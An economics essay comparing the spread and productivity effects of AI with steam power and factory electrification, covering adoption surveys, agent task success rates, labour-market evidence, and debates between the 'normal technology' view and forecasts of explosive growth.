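Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared businesses' expectations with what they reported six months later. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14 per cent. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 per cent were. A government could therefore get six months' warning of AI's spread by surveying firms.

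### Comparison with electric motors

We can compare these speeds with the electrification of American factories by using the growth constant b from the logistic curve. If use rises from a share f₁ to a share f₂ over T years, and the ceiling is F, then

b = [ln(f₂ / (F − f₂)) − ln(f₁ / (F − f₁))] / T

The table assumes that everybody will eventually adopt, so F is 100 per cent.

| Measure | Change | b | Years from 10% to 90% |
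|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI for goods or services, 2023–25 | 3.7% to 10% | 0.5 | 8–9 |
| Firms using AI for any function, Nov 2025–Oct 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.5 | 9 |
| Adults using generative AI, Aug 2025–Aug 2026 | 54.6% to 60.8% | 0.25 | 17 |
| Work hours with generative AI, late 2024–spring 2026 | 4.1% to 6.3% | 0.3 | 15 |
| Work hours with generative AI, late 2024–Aug 2026 | 4.1% to 5.3% | 0.15 | 29 |
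| Electric motors in factory power, 1899–1919 | 5% to 50% | 0.15 | 30 |

AI appears to be spreading among firms more than three times as fast as electric motors spread through factories, but this compares two different measures. A factory with a single motor would have counted as a user by the Census Bureau's standard, whereas the historical figure is the share of all factory power that motors supplied. The share of working hours that involve AI is a closer match, and by this measure AI is spreading between one and two times as fast as motors did. The range is wide because the latest survey alone halves the estimate.

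At 5.3 per cent of hours, AI is roughly where electric motors were in 1899. It got there in under four years, while motors took about sixteen from their first use in a factory. But motors needed generators and wiring, and AI's users already had most of what they needed. The motors' share also counts machines that motors drove, while AI's share counts hours in which people used AI, even if it did only part of the work.

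The estimate of b for adults depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. More than half of adults began using generative AI in less than three years, but the share grew by only six percentage points in the next twelve months. A ceiling of 70 per cent would raise b from 0.25 to about 0.6, so AI could be spreading quickly towards a limit it has nearly reached. We can't tell from two figures which ceiling is right.

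### Reorganised work

The large gains from electricity came after manufacturers redesigned their factories, and most firms have done little similar redesign for AI. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, citing the Census paper, reports that two-thirds of the firms using AI mainly had it assist with tasks. These firms resemble the mill owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts.

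OpenAI's research staff have gone much further by giving work to agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how many of these tasks the agents finish without human help, grouped by how long each would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for longer tasks as well.

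| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents completed a larger share of the longer tasks than they had of the shorter ones in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

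Doubling the success rate can much more than double the benefit. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task anyway. The expected saving in hours is

S = 3p − 0.5

where p is the agent's chance of success. At 23 per cent the researcher saves about 11 minutes on average, and at 46 per cent about 53 minutes. Below 17 per cent it isn't worth asking the agent at all. The half-hour is an invented figure, but with any fixed cost of checking, a steady improvement will bring little benefit at first and then a great deal.

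The measured rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over, so it is not a pure measure of the agents' ability. It would rise if researchers merely learned to pick easier tasks, and fall if they became more ambitious. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly warns that the figure in its title measures the agents' running time, not how many discoveries they made. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

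OpenAI is also an unusual employer because it makes the AI its researchers use, so its real cost is lower than the list price. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, about ten times the daily pay of somebody who earns $60,000 a year, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Another firm would have to pay closer to the full price and might reasonably decide that AI works but is not worth buying yet, as a Norman spinner might have decided about the spinning jenny.

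Elsewhere, use is still light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 per cent used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half of use a week.

### Output and productivity

AI has so far affected American output mainly through the construction of data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (November 2026) estimates that the construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The gain is small compared with the spending because most of the money goes on imports. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

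Those percentages are not comparable with the contributions Crafts calculated for steam, because Furman measures the effect of construction spending, which would appear even if nobody used the data centres.

In the survey series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, people who had used generative AI in the past week estimated how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Averaged across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving rose from 1.4 per cent of working hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure amounts to a little over two hours per AI user in a 40-hour week. This is roughly consistent with Stepler's (2026) finding, in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, that about a third of such workers finished tasks one to two hours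 faster.

The saving grew by about half a percentage point a year. If workers had used all the saved time for equally valuable work, AI would already be adding more to productivity growth than the 0.38 points a year that steam added at its peak in Britain. But output per hour in American businesses was only 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so AI has not visibly raised overall productivity growth.

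Several things could explain the difference. People may overestimate how much time they save, or spend it on longer breaks. Firms may be using the saved time to redesign their work, as in the J-curve. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) add in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that the existing growth trend already includes gains from earlier computer technology. Those gains are fading, so AI has to replace them before it can raise the trend. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. They may not have noticed an effect this small, since a company's output can easily change by 2 per cent for other reasons.

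The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, again less than half a percentage point a year. It is too early to call this slow, since steam and electricity took decades to affect growth most. But part of that time was spent building engines, railways and power grids, so those decades are not a fair guide to a technology that people can use on equipment they already own.

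### Jobs for young workers

Few employers say that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok reports that in a Census Bureau survey supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 per cent of businesses said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it and 95.7 per cent said it had made no difference. Answers two years earlier were almost the same. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared Europe and the United States and also found no clear evidence that employment had changed in the industries that used AI more.

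Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

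The two results could both be right. A weak economy could reduce youth hiring in every occupation while AI reduced it further in a few, and the two countries' labour markets may differ. Deciding which jobs are exposed to AI is harder. Bick and colleagues compared several common exposure ratings with what workers actually did, and the ratings explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences in AI use among occupations. They also doubt measures built from chatbot logs, because a log shows what somebody asked but usually not that person's occupation. Random errors in measuring exposure would normally make a real gap look smaller. They could create a false gap only if the occupations wrongly rated as exposed were losing young workers for some other reason, such as a slump in hiring at technology firms.

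The American result matters because a trade could be shrinking even while employers report no job losses. Victorian bootmaking shrank when young men stopped entering it.

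## Whether AI will follow the historical pattern

In 1899, electric motors had spread through American factories but had not yet visibly raised productivity. Their largest benefits came two decades later. AI has also spread without visibly raising productivity so far, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to keep following this pattern. Their opponents reply that AI, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign a factory or help invent its own successor.

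### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it can still have large effects. They expect those effects to take decades, because a technology passes through several stages and each has its own speed limit. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, companies build applications that use the methods, and people and organisations then decide whether to adopt the applications.

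In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divided the last stage in two and used programming as his example.

| Stage | In programming | Progress by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models that write code | Rapid |
| Applications | Coding agents | Rapid |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to supervise agents properly | Under way |
| Adaptation | Perhaps each team has its own software, and the industry shrinks or moves in-house | Hardly begun |

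He expects adaptation to take decades, and compares it with the 40 years that manufacturers needed to reorganise factories around electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe much office work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. An engineer decides what the customer needs, writes the code, then tests it, installs it and takes responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that the middle layer is perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that third instant and the rest took as long as before, an engineer would produce 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5 times as much. This is a large gain, but much smaller than the tenfold gain people sometimes infer from watching an agent write code.

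They argue that better models alone will not remove the outer layers. A customer may always want a person who answers for the software, but a better model could take over much of the testing and maintenance, so the argument is less convincing for that work.

The same doubt applies to reliability. Narayanan's team measured whether agents give consistent results, handle small changes, detect their own failures and avoid disastrous errors. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent fails at random 30 per cent of the time, someone has to check all its work, but if it always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, it can do those unattended. Unreliability is therefore a good reason for firms to adopt agents slowly, but it is a fault in the models that a laboratory could fix.

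Slow adoption can also slow invention. *Lab vs. Life* describes the stages as feedback loops, in which researchers learn from real use what to improve. Waymo's cars, for example, have been in development for about twenty years. A company can learn how its cars handle freeway closures only by letting them encounter some or by simulating closures very well.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They now put more emphasis on reforming institutions. In medicine, they would ask how regulators could speed up clinical trials, rather than just observe that trials take years. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

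Narayanan and Kapoor allow one main exception, recursive self-improvement. Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" some such discontinuity makes future effects unlike past ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they concede that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. But they also argue there that AI could not remove limits outside the laboratory by improving its own design. If those limits are as firm as they say, self-improvement should hardly threaten the thesis, so the concession suggests that they are less sure of the limits than their argument requires.

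### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Narayanan names four barriers to economic change: unreliability, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation. He says that laboratories will not solve these, which seems right about regulation but too strong about the others. Connecting systems largely means writing software and moving data, which AI already does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he also says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. An AI that could learn on the job might pick up a firm's unwritten rules as a new employee does, in which case one of the slowest parts of adoption would depend on a research result.

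A simple sum shows how much this could help. Let the time a firm needs to reorganise be

T = W/A + C

where W is the time for technical work, A is how many times faster AI makes that work, and C is the time people need to agree and get permission. If W is 24 months and C is 12, the change takes three years without AI. With A at 10 it takes 14.4 months, and however good AI becomes it never takes less than 12. So AI could shorten its own adoption a great deal without making it instant. At present the technical work still needs people. OpenAI, for instance, has sent engineers to help the tractor maker John Deere install its systems.

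AI is also easier to copy than earlier machines. A manufacturer who found a good factory layout in 1920 still had to build a new factory to use it in another town. A software company that has trained an agent to run an accounts department can offer the same agent to every customer. Each copy needs chips and electricity, but nobody has to train it again.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", since people can have access to a technology and ignore it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on a given day. But the example also supports their opponents, because a single change to the product overcame much of a barrier that had seemed to lie in people's habits. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to the thinking model automatically, and use of thinking models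 rose dramatically.

Entrepreneurs could also avoid the habits of old firms by starting new firms. Most machine spinning took place in new mills, whose owners did not wait for cottage spinners to reorganise. A firm that relied on AI from the start would have no staff to retrain or departments to merge. If such firms began with 0.1 per cent of an industry's sales and tripled their share every year, they would have 24 per cent after five years. They would still need customers, money, licences and someone the courts could hold responsible.

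In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Narayanan instead thinks companies that AI owns and runs would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI had good goals, and wants policy to prevent them. That is a reason to ban such companies, but it gives little reason to think they would fail without a ban. Existing firms can refuse to buy AI, but they can't stop a competitor from using it, just as the craftsmen Mokyr describes could not stop their neighbours.

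### Forethought's technological and industrial explosions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by the research group Forethought, explains more fully how the change could be faster than past ones. It estimates that the research work AI can do is growing about 25-fold a year, as companies add chips and models become cheaper to run, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. AI's growth adds little to total effort while its contribution is small, but in the year after the two become equal, the total would rise about thirteenfold, from 2 units to 26.04 (25 from AI and 1.04 from humans). Forethought thinks a "technological explosion" could follow, with a century of progress in a decade.

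A thirteenfold increase in research effort would produce a smaller increase in progress. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated that American research effort rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s without any lasting rise in productivity growth, because new ideas became harder to find. Forethought's forecast therefore depends on research effort continuing to multiply for several years after AI matches human researchers, and on experiments keeping up.

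*The Industrial Explosion*, a later essay from the same group, describes how physical production might follow in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. Much later, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

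If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years. The tenfold gain in the first stage is the hardest to accept. When American manufacturers redesigned their factories in the 1920s, their output rose by 64 per cent in a decade, and AI directing the same workers would have to raise output far more in less time.

Several bottlenecks would remain. A chip factory takes years to build, and each doubling of robots needs more metal, power and sites. Better planning can shorten construction, but concrete still needs time to set. Experiments on people are slow too. Narayanan points out that developing a treatment often requires trials with thousands of people and takes 10 to 15 years. Some of that time can be cut without speeding up biology. The first Covid vaccines went from a published virus genome to authorisation in under a year, after governments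 paid companies to do several steps at once. But a one-year trial cannot fully confirm that a drug prevents heart disease over ten years.

The other bottlenecks are consent and law. A landowner may refuse to sell, a town may vote against a power station, and a legislature may require a human signature. The preemption hypothesis needs to distinguish these delays from the time it takes to build a factory, because construction gives the old order a chance to respond, while a regulator's refusal is already a response.

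Forecasters disagree about when these explosions might start. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gave about 20 per cent. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, would leave the world much less time than steam did.

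*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. It says the later date includes economic deployment, which would suggest slower change. But respondents were asked to judge whether automation was feasible and to ignore adoption, so the 69-year gap cannot show how long they expect adoption to take. The gap more likely arises because people answer differently when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

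### From scarce land to scarce labour

Another argument for rapid growth starts from the estimate by Bouscasse and colleagues that much of the faster growth in British output came from land becoming less important. A pre-industrial economy grew its fuel, fibre and animal feed on land, so growing industries had to compete with food production for space, whereas coal needed hardly any land. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal used in 1800 with firewood would have required about a third of the area of England and Wales, and that by 1850 it would have required one and a half times the whole area.

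Rents fit this account. Population and capital grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land much more expensive, but rents rose far more slowly than output. Coal cannot explain all of this, because English households had burned it since the sixteenth century without a jump in growth, and Britain also saved land by importing cotton and timber. Still, growth can speed up when people find a substitute for whatever was scarcest, even if they get no better at using everything else.

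Labour may now have the place that land had then. Suppose that output is

Y = K^0.4 · L^0.6

where K is machines and L is workers. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 32 per cent. If AI and robots could do all the work, doubling them would double output, and the economy would grow each year by

g = s·v − δ

The yearly growth rate is sv − δ, where s is the share of output that people reinvest, v is the yearly output from each pound's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. With s at 25 per cent, v at 0.3 and δ at 5 per cent, growth is 2.5 per cent, no faster than many economies already grow. If machines became cheap enough to produce their own value in a year, people reinvested half of output and a tenth of the machines wore out, growth would be 40 per cent. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that are cheap to reproduce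 as well as able to replace labour.

This argument suggests a test that needs no forecast of AI's abilities. AI could cause explosive growth in this way if the AI sector came to supply most of the economy's output and used very little labour itself. The sector has to include its whole supply chain, from chip design and manufacture to data centres and electricity. Its labour share is

ℓ = w + Σ aⱼℓⱼ

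where w is the share of AI companies' revenue that goes to wages, aⱼ is the share that goes to supplier j, and ℓⱼ is that supplier's own labour share, worked out in the same way. If wages take 20 per cent of revenue, and suppliers with a labour share of 40 per cent take another 60, the total is 44 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have made a careful estimate of the real ones.

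If the labour share fell steadily as the sector grew, that would be evidence that AI was becoming less dependent on people. But the share also falls when a chip maker with few competitors doubles its prices, even though each chip takes as many people to make as before. A useful estimate would have to separate the extra profits from real savings in labour.

### Tasks that stay scarce

The economist Charles Jones has a more basic objection. Production is a chain of tasks, and he argues that the weak links, meaning the tasks that people can't yet automate, will hold back the total however cheap the others become. A simplified version begins with a product that costs 1 unit, all of it wages. AI takes over tasks that make up a share s of the cost and does them at 1/A of what people charged. The product now costs

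s/A + (1 − s)

| Share of work AI can do | Cost if AI is 10 times cheaper | Cost if AI is free | Wages' share of cost if AI is 10 times cheaper | Wages' share if AI is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 53% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 9% | 50% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If AI can do half the work, even free AI only halves the cost. Jones's argument is a strong reason to expect growth to rise gradually while people still do much of the work. It is a much weaker guide to what happens when AI takes over the last tasks, because going from 99 to 100 per cent of the work removes the limit altogether. An economy with weak links could look normal for years and then change quickly.

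Weak links also make the labour share a poor early warning. In the second row, wages rise from 53 to 92 per cent of the cost as AI gets cheaper, because the human tasks are almost the only expense left. A high labour share would show that people still limited production, but not how close AI was to doing the last tasks.

The table is based on the assumption that every product will always need the same tasks. Firms often drop an expensive task, as shops did when they let customers serve themselves. People may also insist on a human teacher or judge and, as everything else gets cheaper, spend more of their income on these services.

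British farmland was a weak link of this kind. It still fed most of the towns, so landowners' total rents rose even as their share of national income fell, until steamships brought in foreign grain. Workers might likewise earn more in total for a time while their share of income falls.

### Harm in a normal transition

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, the normal pattern included long periods of harm. Early farmers generally had worse diets and more infectious disease than foragers, and their descendants lived with this for thousands of years. According to Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney, life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities was about 30 years in the 1840s, compared with 41 for England and Wales as a whole. The later benefits were enormous, but most of the people who were harmed died before those benefits arrived.

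Farming and industry are only two cases, and critics of technology have an obvious reason to pick them. Vaccines and clean water did good almost at once, and industry probably kept British wages from falling. But none of this helped a woman who lost her spinning work in 1800. Two decades of adaptation would be fast by historical standards and would still last the rest of a 45-year-old's career.

This is a weaker claim than preemption, because people can suffer for decades under an order that stays in place. Still, Parliament had plenty of time to help the hand weavers and did not, which undermines one comfort readers might take from the normal-technology view, that slow change gives governments time to help.

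### Choosing what to compare AI with

The forecast depends heavily on which past events count as similar, which forecasters call the reference-class problem. We should expect the change to take decades if AI belongs with steam, electricity and computers. Hanson's rule gives less than four years if AI instead starts a new growth mode, as farming and industry did. The conquests Kokotajlo cites took about two years. Some writers prefer to compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species, for which humans are the main example.

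A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice matters. If k of n past cases had some outcome, the rule puts the chance that the next one will have it at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

None of the three familiar general-purpose technologies displaced a social order within ten years, which gives AI a 1 in 5 chance of doing so. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 such technologies, from the domestication of plants onwards. If none of the 24 did so either, the chance is 1 in 26. If we instead add the conquests of Mexico and Peru to the first three cases and count both as fast displacements, the chance is 3 in 7. The estimate ranges from 4 to 43 per cent depending only on which past cases we include and how we classify them.

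Asking why each earlier technology spread slowly, and whether AI shares the cause, is more useful than adding more cases, because somebody has to decide which cases qualify. Steam spread slowly largely because of its fuel costs, and electricity because existing factory buildings were not laid out for it. AI's users mostly have the equipment they need, but their firms have jobs, contracts and habits built around people, which could slow AI as the old factory layouts slowed electricity.

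Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when it identifies causes like these and weakest when it uses electricity's 40 years as a guide to AI. They admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. A middle forecast of, say, fifteen years could therefore match neither likely outcome.

### What differs from steam

The speed of AI's spread differs from that of steam most clearly between countries. Many countries got steam engines generations after Britain did, so their rulers could see the results before deciding what to do. AI companies can offer a new model in much of the world on the same day, so the old order elsewhere loses most of that warning. How intensively firms use AI still depends on how they reorganise, and there the difference in speed between AI and electric motors has so far been much smaller.

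Some differences between AI and the industrial revolution make it easier for societies to respond, and others make it harder. Most workers whom AI might replace in democracies can vote, which spinners and weavers could not, and governments already have regulators, unemployment insurance and some power over AI developers. Officials can also use AI to draft rules and detect changes sooner. But workers cannot put pressure on an employer by threatening to strike once it no longer needs them. Unlike steam engines, AI can also give political advice and write propaganda for whichever side pays for it.

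Using AI requires little that people don't already have, but producing it depends on much rarer things than producing steam engines did. By 1800 many British workshops could build a steam engine, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A few governments could therefore slow the supply of AI by restricting chips, which no government could have done with steam engines. Their power to do this shrinks as companies stockpile chips and get more work out of each one.

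The chance that AI will cause a discontinuity in growth depends on how much human labour it replaces. Steam engines replaced muscle and coal replaced land, but the mines, mills and railways needed more workers, and wages eventually rose. If AI can do all the work people do, including invention, the size of the population will no longer limit growth. But if even a tenth of the necessary tasks still need people, the limit will remain, and the people who do those tasks may be very well paid.
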